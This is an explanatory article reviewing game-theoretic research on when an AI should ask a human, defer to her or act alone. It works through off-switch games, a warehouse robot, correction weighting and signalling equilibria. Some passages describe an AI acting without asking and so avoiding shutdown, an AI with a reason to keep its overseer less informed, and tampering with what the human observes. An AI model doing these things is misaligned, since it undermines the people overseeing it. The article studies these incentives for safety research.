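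Better information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of rules, even when it reduces asking, provided that "less informed" means that noise has been added to each side's observations separately. Garber and colleagues derive this from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. The game with two numbers shows why the condition matters. Suppose the AI sees nothing and the human learns only whether the numbers match. Together they know less than before, since neither knows any number. But the payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 because the human can now approve exactly when the numbers differ. Her observation combines facts that the two sides used to hold separately.

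### Messages that fall short of a full report

Adding possible messages can't lower the best payoff the human and the AI can achieve, since both could ignore the additions. But it can make the AI ask more or less often.

In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, the AI can make any of three observations, two of which are rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks, and the payoff is 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, an optimal rule is to ask only in the two rare cases, telling the human which has occurred, and to act without asking in the common case. This raises the payoff to 9.75, while the probability of asking can be arbitrarily close to zero. With a third message, the AI can always ask and tell the human which observation it made, which raises the payoff to 10.25.

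The published example has a small flaw. With two messages, the AI would do equally well if it also asked in the common case, using the same message it sends for one of the rare cases. Raising one payoff in the table by half breaks this tie, so the claim that extra messages can reduce asking still holds.

In another example, the AI asks more when the human can send messages. When she can send one of two messages, the AI asks in 40% of cases and the pair makes no mistakes, for a payoff of 1.3. When she can't send any, it asks in only 20% of cases and the payoff is 1. Garber and colleagues count the lower rate as less deference. However, whenever the AI doesn't ask, it drops the proposal and so switches itself off. Because it isn't avoiding shutdown, this result is less worrying than the ones in which the AI goes ahead.

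### Finding the best pair of rules

Nine rules are easy to compare by hand, but an AI with 20 possible observations has 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. Once one side's rule is fixed, the other side's best reply is easy to calculate. But improving the two rules in turn can end at a poor equilibrium, like the one where the coding agent never asks and the executive never looks.

Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of rules reaches a given payoff is *NP-complete*. Finding the best pair is therefore *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. Their proof uses max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups.

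Max-cut becomes an off-switch game when the AI and the human each receive a random point from a network of n points. The proposal is worth n² if their points are linked, 0 if they are not, and −n⁴ if both have the same point. The penalty for matching points is so large that the AI should never act without asking, and should never ask when it has a point that would lead the human to approve. Their rules therefore divide the points into those that lead the AI to ask and those that lead the human to approve. Each pair of points has probability 1/n², so every link between the two groups adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff. The best rules are the ones that put the most links between the groups, so finding them means solving max-cut.

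This hardness is one reason not to expect real systems to behave exactly as in the examples. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that fails to find the optimum may behave in ways their results don't describe.

### Whether the AI should ask anyway

Garber and colleagues see reason to worry that the AI sometimes acts without asking the human, even at the joint optimum, which is by definition the best outcome for her. The payoff in the model, they argue, may not capture everything she cares about. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff could do real harm.

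One response is to make deference a goal in itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi strictly ranks five goals, including deference, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task, and claims to prove exact corrigibility for one round of this game. An assistant that put deference first would presumably ask about both kinds of code in the file example, and earn 1 instead of 1.75. If it could also tell the user which code it had, the pair would earn the full 2 even when the assistant put deference first.

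A real assistant could easily mention which version its code is for, so the trade-off matters more when the AI's knowledge is too extensive or technical to pass on, as with the race condition. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

Even an optimal assistant may interfere with what the human observes. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation on a wider class of assistance games, identifies three separate factors that can cause this.

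### Weighing a correction against the AI's own evidence

In these games the human's answer is final. A real system may be able to act against that answer, so it also needs a way to judge whether a correction is right when its own evidence suggests otherwise.

Take an invented case. At the start, the AI thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, which is odds of 1 to 1. It then finds evidence that is eight times as likely to turn up if the proposal is good, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favour. The human hasn't heard this evidence and relies on separate information of her own. She stops the proposal, and she is known to stop bad proposals five times as often as good ones. Her correction therefore divides the odds by 5:

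$$1\times 8\times\tfrac{1}{5}=1.6,\qquad P(\text{good})=\frac{1.6}{2.6}\approx 0.62.$$

The proposal still has about a 62% chance of being good. Suppose it gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Going ahead is then worth about 0.62 − 2 × 0.38 = −0.15, so the AI should accept the correction even though the proposal is probably good. In general, going ahead is worthwhile only if the odds in favour exceed the ratio of harm to benefit, which is 2 here. Corrections of other strengths give the following results.

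| Strength of the correction | Chance that the proposal is good | If harm equals benefit | If harm is twice the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.89 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 3 to 1 against | 0.73 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 5 to 1 against | 0.62 | Go ahead | Stop |
| 10 to 1 against | 0.44 | Stop | Stop |

The strength of a correction depends on both error rates from the one-sided game. It is (1 − e₂)/e₁, the probability that the supervisor stops a bad proposal divided by the probability that she stops a good one. If she stops 75% of bad proposals and 15% of good ones, her corrections have a strength of 5 to 1. If she stops only 20% of bad proposals but just 2% of good ones, the strength is 10 to 1. So the rare objections of an inattentive supervisor who misses most problems can deserve more weight than those of a careful colleague who objects more freely.

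Philosophers have studied the same calculation as a question about learning from other people's opinions. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose a family of rules for it in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) examines one rule, upco, which for opinions about objective chances in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. With even prior odds, this means multiplying the two sides' odds, as above. If the prior odds are not even, the product counts them twice, so the AI has to divide by them once.

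Multiplying the odds is right only if the two sides have separate evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) bases the choice between two ways of combining opinions on whether the opinions rest on shared or private information. Suppose two reviewers, starting from even odds, each conclude that a change is safe at 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1 (94%) if they ran different tests, but still 4 to 1 (80%) if they both read the same test report.

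### A correction made after hearing the AI's evidence

An AI should treat a correction differently if the human has already heard its case. Suppose the AI reports its evidence before she decides. She starts from even odds, her own evidence is 5 to 1 against the proposal, and the AI's is 8 to 1 in favour, so her combined odds are 1.6 to 1 in favour. She still stops the proposal, because the harm if it is bad would be twice the benefit if it is good.

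If she tells the AI her odds, it should adopt them, because her 1.6 already includes the AI's own 8. An AI that multiplied the two would count the same evidence twice. It would get 12.8 to 1, or a 93% chance that the proposal is good, and would wrongly conclude that she had made a mistake.

Often the human will say only "stop", but the AI can still infer something about what she knows. Her own evidence must be worth more than 4 to 1 against to bring odds of 8 to 1 below 2 to 1, so stopping is right whatever that evidence is. This is another case of the redundancy result, in which the AI's observations add nothing to hers once it has reported everything, and she can decide alone.

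An AI may learn much less from a stop if the person hasn't heard its evidence. If the prior odds are even and the harm would be twice the benefit, she would stop the proposal with no evidence at all, and would approve it only if her evidence favoured it by more than 2 to 1. Explaining its evidence before she answers therefore lets the AI learn more from a refusal and gives her a better basis for the decision.

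All of this assumes that the person correcting the AI understood its evidence and gave it the right weight. An executive who hears that a change has passed "a concurrency test" may not know what that shows. Her correction then rests only on her own information, and the AI can treat it as independent of its own evidence. But the AI can't easily tell whether she misunderstood the evidence or had strong reasons of her own. It can explain the evidence in plainer words and ask again, which is less risky than overruling her on a guess.

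She may also be right to discount what the AI tells her. If evidence that the AI rates at 8 to 1 is worth only 3 to 1, her independent evidence of 5 to 1 against lowers the odds to 0.6 to 1, and she should stop the proposal even when the possible harm is only as large as the benefit.

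## The rule that is best for both together

In the file-deletion game, there is no penalty for asking, yet the AI still does best by sometimes acting alone. Tong's preprint of July 2026 adds a penalty for asking. Its game has the same moves as Overman and Bayati's, in which neither side has private information, but it adds the private information that Garber and colleagues studied. The human knows what she wants, and the AI knows how good its proposal is. Tong derives an exact rule for when the AI should ask in the smallest version of this problem.

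### The robot and the shelf

Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch a load at high speed. The robot has inspected the shelf and knows whether it is sound. Its operator can't judge shelves and sees only a dashboard showing how each retrieval turned out. Nine in ten retrievals from an unsound shelf end with a toppled stack or a dropped load, but none from a sound shelf do.

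The payoff of a proposal combines what the two sides know:

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\sum_{o} O_\omega(o)\,R_\theta(o).$$

Here o is a possible outcome, O_ω(o) is its probability when the AI's type is ω, and R_θ(o) is its value to a human of type θ. The AI knows the probabilities and the human knows the values, so neither can work out the sum alone.

In the login example, the agent's discovery changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and the executive's priorities change their values. Suppose a defective rewrite causes failed logins half the time, and a sound one never does. An executive who puts reliability first values a smooth release at +4 and failed logins at −24, so a defective rewrite is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−24) = −10 to her. One who puts speed first values them at +4 and −2, so the same rewrite is worth +1 to her. These are the payoffs in the original login table.

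The warehouse also has two types of operator. A *cautious* operator gains 430 from a retrieval if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it isn't. A *tolerant* operator never loses by letting the robot go ahead, even if the shelf is unsound. Stopping the retrieval is worth 0 to both types. The shelf is unsound with probability q = 0.30, and the robot assigns probability b = 0.5 to the operator being cautious. Asking a question lowers the payoff by 100, and examining the proposal doesn't lower it.

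### Choosing both rules at once

Nobody in the warehouse knows both types, so nobody can pick the best move in each case. But the two sides can agree on a pair of rules beforehand. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains how to find the best pair by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both sides know. The coordinator gives each side a *prescription*, which tells it what to do for each thing it might privately observe. The coordinator can therefore plan for both sides without ever learning the state of the shelf or the operator's type.

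In Tong's model, the robot's prescription is a set B of AI types that ask, and the operator's is a set C of human types that oversee. With two types on each side, there are four possible sets for each, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A tolerant operator has no reason to stop anything, so only the cautious operator's response needs comparing. The table gives the average gain per round compared with a robot that always acts.

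| The robot asks about | A cautious operator approves | A cautious operator stops the retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **No shelves** | 0 | 0 |
| **Unsound shelves only** | −30 | +96 |
| **Sound shelves only** | −70 | −220.5 |
| **All shelves** | −100 | −124.5 |

Under the rule that is best for both together, the robot asks whenever it finds an unsound shelf, which happens in 30% of rounds. Each question lowers their joint payoff by 100. Half the time the operator is cautious and avoids a loss of 840, so asking prevents an average loss of 420. The average gain per round is therefore 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96.

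For any number of types, the gain is

$$\Delta(B,C)=-c_{\text{ask}}\sum_{\omega\in B}P(\omega)+\sum_{\omega\in B}\sum_{\theta\in C}P(\theta,\omega)\,\bigl[D_B(\theta,\omega)-c_{\text{ov}}\bigr].$$

The first sum is what the pair loses by asking questions, whoever the operator turns out to be. The second covers the cases in which the AI asks and the human examines the proposal. D_B(θ, ω) is how much better her correction is than letting the proposal through. It depends on B because she chooses her correction using what she infers from the question, and that inference depends on the rule.

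So one can't optimise the two rules separately. If the robot asks only about unsound shelves, the cautious operator should stop the retrieval when it asks. If it asks about every shelf, she learns nothing from a question. Under her prior belief the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she should approve it. The robot's best rule also depends on hers. It should ask only about unsound shelves if she would then stop the retrieval, and never ask if she would approve it.

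The top left cell is a poor equilibrium like the one in the login case, so a designer who starts there and tries to improve one rule at a time stays at 0. The cell's shortfall from the optimum grows with the harm. If the harm to the cautious operator from an unsound shelf were 8,400 instead of 840, the shortfall would be 0.30 × (4,200 − 100) = 1,230 a round.

The robot can't do better by choosing at random whether to ask. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, explain why this holds in general for games with a shared payoff. A randomised pair of rules is a mixture of fixed pairs, so its payoff is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them.

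Randomising can also do harm by making questions harder to interpret. Suppose a robot asks about every unsound shelf and tosses a coin to decide whether to ask about each sound one. If the operator replies as well as she can, the gain is 96 when the robot never asks about sound shelves and −100 when it always does. The average of the two is −2, but the robot with the coin gets about −14, because the operator has to give one reply to a mixed set of questions, whereas she could have adjusted her reply to either fixed rule. Tong's proof uses this property. When the operator replies optimally, the gain is a convex function of the robot's probabilities of asking, so it reaches its maximum where every probability is 0 or 1.

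If we rule out randomness, the search is finite, but it grows as quickly with the number of types as it does in the file-deletion game. The search is shorter when the operator has few types, because once we fix what each type would do if asked, we can decide separately for each kind of shelf whether asking is better than not asking. With two types of operator who can each approve or stop, there are only four combined plans, so we can find the optimum with four rounds of simple sums.

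The shortcut fails when both sides have many types. Garber and colleagues found that their own search is NP-hard, and Chu and Halpern show that shared-payoff games can be NP-hard too, even when each player's observation leaves at most three possible states of the world. The difficulty comes from having to fit many overlapping cases together and doesn't require either player to be very uncertain.

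### When the robot should ask

In the two-type case there is a formula for the answer. Write h for the size of the harm to a cautious operator, here 840. If the robot asks only about unsound shelves and cautious operators stop those retrievals, the gain is

$$q\,\bigl[\,b\,(h-c_{\text{ov}})-c_{\text{ask}}\,\bigr],$$

which is positive when

$$b>b^*=\frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{h-c_{\text{ov}}}.$$

With these numbers b* is 100/840, or about 0.12. The robot should ask about an unsound shelf even if the chance that its operator minds is only one in eight. If b is below b*, it should never ask.

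No other set of questions does better. Both types of operator want a retrieval from a sound shelf, so asking about a sound shelf can only waste 100 or lead an operator to stop a good proposal. It also makes the other questions less informative. If the robot started asking about sound shelves while cautious operators kept stopping everything, the gain would fall by 0.7 × (215 + 100) = 220.5, from 96 to −124.5.

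Doubling the ask cost to 200 doubles the threshold b* from 0.12 to 0.24. Adding an oversight cost of 100 instead raises b* only to about 0.14. The increase is small because, under the optimal rule, only cautious operators examine anything, and only when they are about to avoid a much larger loss.

The prior probability of harm, q, does not appear in b*. By the time the robot has to choose, it has already found that the shelf is unsound. What matters then is whether the operator minds, and how often shelves are unsound makes no difference. Nor does the operator need q to interpret a question, since under this rule a question means that the shelf is certainly unsound. (An operator who ignored that and kept to her prior would expect +49 and approve.)

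But q, the share of shelves that are unsound, does determine how much the rule is worth overall. The average gain per question is 420 − 100 = 320 whatever q is, so the rule gains 96 a round if 30% of shelves are unsound and 3.2 if 1% are. In both cases, the robot should be equally ready to ask when it finds an unsound shelf.

These results assume that the inspection is never wrong. If the robot's sensor instead flags 90% of unsound shelves and 10% of sound ones, then with q = 0.30 a flagged shelf is unsound with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. A cautious operator now expects to lose about 579 from the retrieval instead of 840, and the threshold rises to 0.17. With q = 0.05, a flagged shelf is unsound with probability of only 0.32, and she expects to gain about 22. She should approve, so the robot has no reason to ask, however likely it thinks she is to be cautious. The base rate therefore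 matters again when the sensor can be wrong. Many real warnings can be wrong in this way, including a coding agent's suspicion that it has found a race condition.

### Where the threshold stops applying

Tong's robot can act or ask, but it can't drop the proposal by itself, as the AI in the off-switch game can, so asking only has to beat acting. If the robot could leave the load on a shelf it found unsound, it would get 0 for certain. Asking would get more than that only if a tolerant operator had enough to gain from the retrieval. With b = 0.5 and an ask cost of 100, she would have to value the retrieval at more than 200 even from an unsound shelf. Tong assumes only that she values it at 0 or more. If she values it at 50, the robot should leave the load without asking.

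The formula for b* also assumes that the two types are independent, so that finding an unsound shelf tells the robot nothing about the operator. In a real warehouse, the types may be correlated. For example, the oldest shelves may hold the most fragile goods and have cautious operators. Suppose 10% of operators are cautious overall, but 30% of those responsible for unsound shelves are. A robot that used the overall figure would stay silent, since 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.12. But it should ask, because the probability that the operator is cautious, given an unsound shelf, is 0.30. With two types on each side, using this conditional probability is enough to correct the one-round rule. Tong leaves open how correlation changes the wider comparison between the joint optimum and a human who ignores the information in a question.

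Tong's general formula allows any correction, but the derivation of b* allows only stopping, which suits a supervisor without technical knowledge. If an operator could instead order a slow retrieval, worth 200 to her even from an unsound shelf, her correction would gain 1,040 over the proposal instead of 840, and b* would fall to about 0.10. A tolerant operator might also prefer the slow retrieval. A question would then be useful to both types, and the robot should ask even more readily. If slow retrieval were also better from a sound shelf, asking only about unsound shelves might no longer be best.

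Another restriction is that the operator can't step in unless the robot asks. This does no harm in the main example, because under the optimal rule the robot stays silent only when the shelf is sound, and nobody wants to interrupt a retrieval from a sound shelf. The restriction is harmful if cautious operators are rare and bad shelves are common. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the robot never asks, because 0.1 is below the threshold. A cautious operator expects (430 − 840)/2 = −205 from each retrieval, so she would stop them all if she could.

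People who supervise coding agents can interrupt them while they work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives figures from an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in around 9%. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically also rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Tong's model fits the new users' approach much better than the experienced users'.

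The model treats the ask cost as a fixed number, which is reasonable for one robot with one operator. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. It can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. One agent's question may delay the answer to another's. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task on its own will always pick the right question to answer first. They also find that it can be better for an agent to ask early when it has other work to do, because it can keep working while it waits.

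Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. Across 864 simulated cases, it lowered costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulations rest on the optimistic assumptions that every answer is correct and that the agents know how likely their searches are to succeed.

Wang and colleagues' model has no harmful proposals, but the same crowding would change Tong's threshold. If the robot's question also delayed other robots, bringing its total cost to 450, b* would be about 0.54. A robot with b = 0.5 should then say nothing about the unsound shelf and fetch the load. The rule would thus allow more harm in the warehouses where the operator was busiest. A manager who saw this might do better to hire a second operator than to adjust the robots, although the model treats the number of supervisors as fixed.

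Tong supports the rule with proofs and an example, but reports no experiment. The closest evidence comes from Overman and Bayati, who trained two language models with 30 billion parameters each on simulated tasks with vague instructions. One model was the agent and the other was its overseer. The models learned to coordinate at risky steps, and safety violations fell. This suggests two learners can find a workable pair of rules for these moves. But the experiment doesn't test the threshold, because neither model had private information of the kind Tong describes.

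To use the threshold, an AI would also need figures for b, h and the costs. Tong's robot knows exactly how much each type of operator would lose, and is unsure only which type it is working for. In the example, with b = 0.5 and an ask cost of 100, the AI should ask whenever the harm exceeds 200, so it could underestimate the true figure of 840 by a factor of four and still make the right choice. If it thought only 15% of operators were cautious, the harm would have to exceed 667, and an estimate a quarter too low would stop it from asking.

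## What goes wrong when the human ignores what an ask reveals

The threshold b* assumes that a cautious operator takes a question as proof that the shelf is unsound. Tong compares her with an operator who follows the myopic rule and ignores what the question reveals. This second operator may do so without being careless, perhaps because nobody has explained to her in which cases the robot asks, or because the screen hides the significance of its questions.

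### The myopic rule

Let f_L be what a cautious operator gains from a retrieval when the shelf is sound (430), and f_H what she gains when it is unsound (−840). On her prior belief, letting the retrieval go ahead is worth (1 − q)f_L + q f_H. Overseeing and stopping it is worth −c_ov. The ask cost doesn't affect the comparison, because the robot has already asked. She therefore oversees only if

$$(1-q)f_L+q f_H<-c_{\text{ov}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>q^*=\frac{f_L+c_{\text{ov}}}{f_L-f_H}.$$

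In the warehouse, q* is 430/1270, or about 0.34. At q = 0.30, the human goes by her prior estimate of +49 and would approve the retrieval even if the robot asked. The robot can predict this, and asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask. It fetches the load from a shelf it knows to be unsound, and the stack topples into the aisle seven times in ten.

The benefit of a sound retrieval affects q* but not b*. If that benefit doubled to 860, q* would rise to 0.51, so an operator who ignores questions will tolerate more unsound shelves from a robot that is more useful when the shelf is sound. The oversight cost also affects q* more than b*. A cost of 100 raises q* from 0.34 to 0.42 but raises b* by only about 0.02, because the myopic operator weighs the cost against her average estimate, which is close to zero, whereas an operator who understands the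 question weighs it against a certain loss of 840.

### Where the two rules differ

The two thresholds divide the possible cases into four.

| | q at most 0.34 | q above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| **b at most 0.12** | The robot never asks under either rule | The robot never asks under either rule |
| **b above 0.12** | The robot asks about unsound shelves at the joint optimum, but never asks a myopic operator | The robot asks about unsound shelves under either rule |

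The rules differ only in the bottom left cell, which Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm. There, the robot knows that the retrieval is harmful. Asking would be worthwhile if the operator understood the question, but this operator would approve the retrieval.

When q is above 0.34, a myopic operator would stop any retrieval the robot asked about, because her prior favors stopping all of them. The robot therefore asks only about unsound shelves, and they reach the joint optimum even though she learns nothing from the questions.

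Tong doesn't work out how the loss varies with q, but it follows from the formula for the gain. With b = 0.5 and q no higher than q*, the myopic rule loses 320q a round compared with the joint optimum. That is 32 if 10% of shelves are unsound and 96 if 30% are. The loss from ignoring questions peaks at about 108 at q*, when unsound shelves are almost common enough to worry the operator, and drops to zero above q*.

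A cautious operator who follows the myopic rule can therefore earn more when more shelves are unsound. If 30% are unsound, she earns 49 a round on average. If 34% are unsound, she earns about 250, because she would now stop a retrieval if asked, and so the robot starts asking. Her earnings don't fall back to 49 until about 72% of shelves are unsound. Similarly, an operator who wrongly believed 40% of shelves were unsound would do as well as possible in a warehouse where only 30% were, provided the robot knew how she would respond.

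Rare but severe harm is a harder case. If 1% of shelves are unsound, a myopic operator approves every retrieval unless the harm exceeds about 42,600. At the joint optimum, with b = 0.5, the robot asks whenever the harm exceeds 200. The myopic operator still approves only when the expected benefit at least matches the expected harm, so with no oversight cost the average loss from her rule can't exceed b(1 − q)f_L a round, which is always below 215 here. With a harm of 42,000, the average loss is about 209 a round, but that would be little comfort to a cautious operator, who would experience it as a loss of 42,000 in one round out of a hundred.

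The size of the region also depends on whether the operator can learn about the shelf by overseeing. In the model she can't, so she can only approve or stop the retrieval on the belief she already has. Suppose instead that overseeing meant paying 100 for a technician who would find out for certain whether the shelf was sound. At q = 0.30 this would be worth 0.7 × 430 − 100 = 201 to her, compared with 49 from approving. Even a myopic operator would then check if asked, so the robot should ask. The same is true for any q above about 0.12, until unsound shelves become so common that it is better to stop without checking. The myopic rule is therefore most dangerous for a supervisor who can't check, like the executive who can't read code.

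The other feature is that the robot can't drop the proposal. If it could, ignored questions would matter less. Suppose a tolerant operator values a retrieval from an unsound shelf at 500. Asking an operator who understands the question is then worth 150 on average, and leaving the load is worth 0. The myopic rule loses 45 a round instead of 96. If the tolerant operator valued the retrieval at 200 or less, the myopic rule would lose nothing.

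### Two equilibria and a way to choose between them

Even an operator who draws conclusions from the robot's questions can end up in the poor equilibrium described earlier, in which the robot never asks and she would approve if it did. Is there any reason to expect the joint optimum instead?

The robot never asks a question in the worse equilibrium, so the operator can't use Bayes' rule to infer what a question would mean. She is free to believe anything about it, including that the robot asks at random. Cho and Kreps (1987) point out in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* that games in which one side signals private information typically have many equilibria for this reason. They propose limits on what the receiver of an unexpected message may believe.

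One of these limits is the *intuitive criterion*. The teaching handout *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017) explains that an equilibrium fails this test if some type of sender would gain from sending an unexpected message if the receiver recognised that type, and no other type could gain from sending it, whatever the receiver believed.

Tong doesn't apply this test, but it is easy to apply to the warehouse. If b = 0.5 and we start from the equilibrium in which the robot never asks, an unexpected question changes the expected payoff as follows.

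| The robot asks about | A cautious operator approves | A cautious operator stops the retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **An unsound shelf** | −100 | +320 |
| **A sound shelf** | −100 | −315 |

A robot with a sound shelf loses by asking, however the operator interprets it, while a robot with an unsound shelf gains 320 if she understands. She should therefore conclude from an ask that the shelf is unsound and stop the retrieval, so a robot with an unsound shelf should ask. The worse equilibrium thus fails the test, and the same reasoning works for any b above b*. If b is below b*, a robot with an unsound shelf can't gain by asking either, so the equilibrium survives, as it should, because never asking is then the joint optimum.

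Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, study a related test. They look for a group of sender types who would gain from an unexpected message whatever the receiver believed about which of them had sent it, while no type outside the group would. In the warehouse, robots with unsound shelves are the only such group when b is above b*, so the two tests give the same result.

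The argument depends on the ask cost. If it were zero, a robot with a sound shelf would lose nothing by asking an operator who approved, and whether she could rule out a sound shelf would depend on how the test treated ties. The ask cost discourages useful questions, but it also makes the ones that are asked more convincing.

But the tests depend on the operator treating an unexpected question as deliberate and working out what the robot stood to gain by asking. She might reasonably suspect a software fault instead. If faults produced questions equally often for sound and unsound shelves, the probability that the shelf was unsound would still be 0.30, and she would be right to approve.

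Garber and colleagues connect the human who ignores the AI's choice to *level-k* models, in which a level-0 player acts at random and players at higher levels respond to opponents from lower ones. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason at level 1 or 2.

A level-1 operator assumes that the robot asks at random, so she learns nothing from a question and follows the myopic rule. A level-2 operator can assume that the robot expects her to answer at random. Such a robot would ask only about unsound shelves. If tolerant operators gain nothing from those shelves, a random answer would prevent an average loss of 210, which exceeds the ask cost of 100. The level-2 operator would therefore take a question as a warning and stop the retrieval, so one more step of reasoning is enough to avoid the harm in this example.

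### When the robot also asks about sound shelves

Sometimes an operator who reasons perfectly should ignore questions. Suppose the robot asks about every unsound shelf and also about a share a of the sound ones. Once it asks, the probability that the shelf is unsound is

$$P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{ask})=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)a}.$$

A cautious operator should stop the retrieval only if this is above q*, which requires

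$$a<\frac{q(1-q^*)}{q^*(1-q)}.$$

When q = 0.30, the limit is about 0.84, so even if the robot asks about four out of five sound shelves, the operator should still stop every retrieval it asks about. When q = 0.05, the limit is only about 0.10.

Even when a question should change her decision under these limits, asking it may no longer be worthwhile. With b = 0.5, each question about an unsound shelf gains 320 on average, and each question about a sound shelf loses 315, so asking is worthwhile only up to about one false alarm for every true one. But the operator should keep stopping retrievals until there are nearly two false alarms for every true one, because the harm she avoids is nearly twice the benefit she gives up.

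| Share of shelves that are unsound | A question should change her decision if the robot asks about fewer than | Asking beats never asking if the robot asks about fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 84% of sound shelves | 44% of sound shelves |
| **10%** | 22% | 11% |
| **5%** | 10% | 5% |
| **1%** | 2% | 1% |

Between the two limits, the robot's questions are credible, and the operator interprets each one correctly and gives the best possible answer, yet the pair would still do better if the robot never asked.

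A designer who tells the robot to ask whenever it has the slightest doubt can easily exceed both limits. Suppose 5% of shelves are unsound, and the robot asks about all of them and one in eight of the sound ones. A question then means a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound. The operator should approve, so every unsound shelf leads to the same harm as if the robot had never asked, and the questions also lose about 17 a round. The fault would be in the robot's rule for asking, though an observer who saw her approve everything might accuse her of ignoring the robot. Tong recommends an interface that makes questions credible, or one that keeps them scarce enough to be informative.

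The same formula shows how strong the evidence from a question must be before the operator should stop the retrieval. At q = 0.30 she should stop it if the robot is at least 1.2 times as likely to ask about an unsound shelf as about a sound one. At q = 0.05 the robot must be nearly 10 times as likely, and at q = 0.01 about 51 times. The myopic rule loses the most when q is just below q*, where an operator can avoid the loss by treating a question as even slight evidence that the shelf is unsound. A short explanation of when the robot asks might be enough to persuade her to do that. When the harm is rare, she needs good reason to think that the robot hardly ever asks without cause.

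### When better information lowers the payoff

Garber and colleagues study the same neglect in their game of private observations. Their human approves a proposal if its average value, given only what she has seen herself, is positive. This is the myopic rule without an oversight cost. One practical advantage is that finding the best pair of rules is no longer NP-hard. Her rule doesn't depend on the AI's, so one can compute hers directly and then quickly find the AI's best reply.

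The earlier guarantee that better information can't lower the best payoff now holds only for information given to the AI. Because the human's rule is fixed, the AI faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, in which extra information can't hurt. But giving the human better information can lower the payoff.

Garber and colleagues prove this with an example in which all six cells are equally likely. The human sees something about the row, the AI sees the column, and stopping the proposal is worth 0.

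| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | +1 | +1 |
| **Row 2** | +2 | −3 |
| **Row 3** | −4 | −4 |

Suppose at first that she can recognise row 3 but can't tell rows 1 and 2 apart. The average payoff over those two rows is +1/4, so she approves unless she sees row 3. The AI asks in column A and drops the proposal in column B. The proposal goes ahead in the top two cells of column A, so the average payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

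Now suppose she sees the exact row. The average in row 2 is −1/2, so she starts refusing there, even when the AI asks in column A, where the proposal is worth +2. The AI's best policy is then to ask in both columns, so that the proposal goes ahead only in row 1. The average payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

Her new information is accurate, and she reasons correctly from it alone, but it lowers the payoff because it leads her to refuse a proposal that the AI has already checked. A human who knew that the AI asked only in column A would approve in row 2, and the payoff would stay at 1/2, the same as without the new information.

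An AI in this position has a reason to keep the human less informed, even though their goals are identical. Garber and colleagues compare this with earlier examples in which an AI tampers with what the human can observe. The AI would no longer have this reason if the human understood its questions.

Some of the strange effects of private information don't depend on what a question reveals. In the three-version variant of the file-deletion game, the AI asks less often when the user can see her full version number. Garber and colleagues show that this still happens if she ignores the AI's choice, because her answers are the same either way. The same is true of the bug-fixing assistant that asks less often when it knows less. An AI can therefore have a reason to consult people less even when it isn't using its questions as a signal.

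### The same reward but different models of the world

In the warehouse, both sides agree on how often shelves are unsound and on what happens when the robot uses one. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies a case where the human and the AI want the same result but disagree about how the world works. The AI has the correct probabilities and commits to a way of behaving. The human chooses her best response using incorrect probabilities, and she can override the AI but incurs a penalty for doing so.

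One of the paper's examples is a car whose driver overestimates the risk of an accident in the fast lanes. To use an invented number, suppose an override reduces the payoff by 1.

| Lane | What it is really worth | What the driver thinks it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 10 | 3 |
| **Middle** | 8 | 4.5 |
| **Slow** | 5 | 5 |

An AI that assumes the driver shares its view picks the fast lane. She expects 3 from staying there and 5 − 1 = 4 from taking over, so she moves to the slow lane and the pair gets 4. If she had been driving from the start, they would have got 5. An AI that knows what she believes picks the middle lane instead. She expects 4.5 from staying there, which is more than the 4 she expects from taking over, so she doesn't override the AI and the pair gets 8.

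Dimitrakakis and colleagues find the same pattern in two simulated tasks, a motorway and a grid in which an agent gathers food and maintains a shelter. An AI that knew the human's beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed she shared its own. When the penalty for overriding was small, the second AI did worse than a human in full control. Larger penalties brought the results closer to the optimum because the human intervened less. In the invented example, a penalty of 2.5 would make the driver accept the fast lane.

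They also prove a limit on how much an AI can lose by assuming the human shares its model, but the limit is very loose. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the simulations, it exceeds all the available reward once the two sides' probabilities for the next step differ by a total of 0.025.

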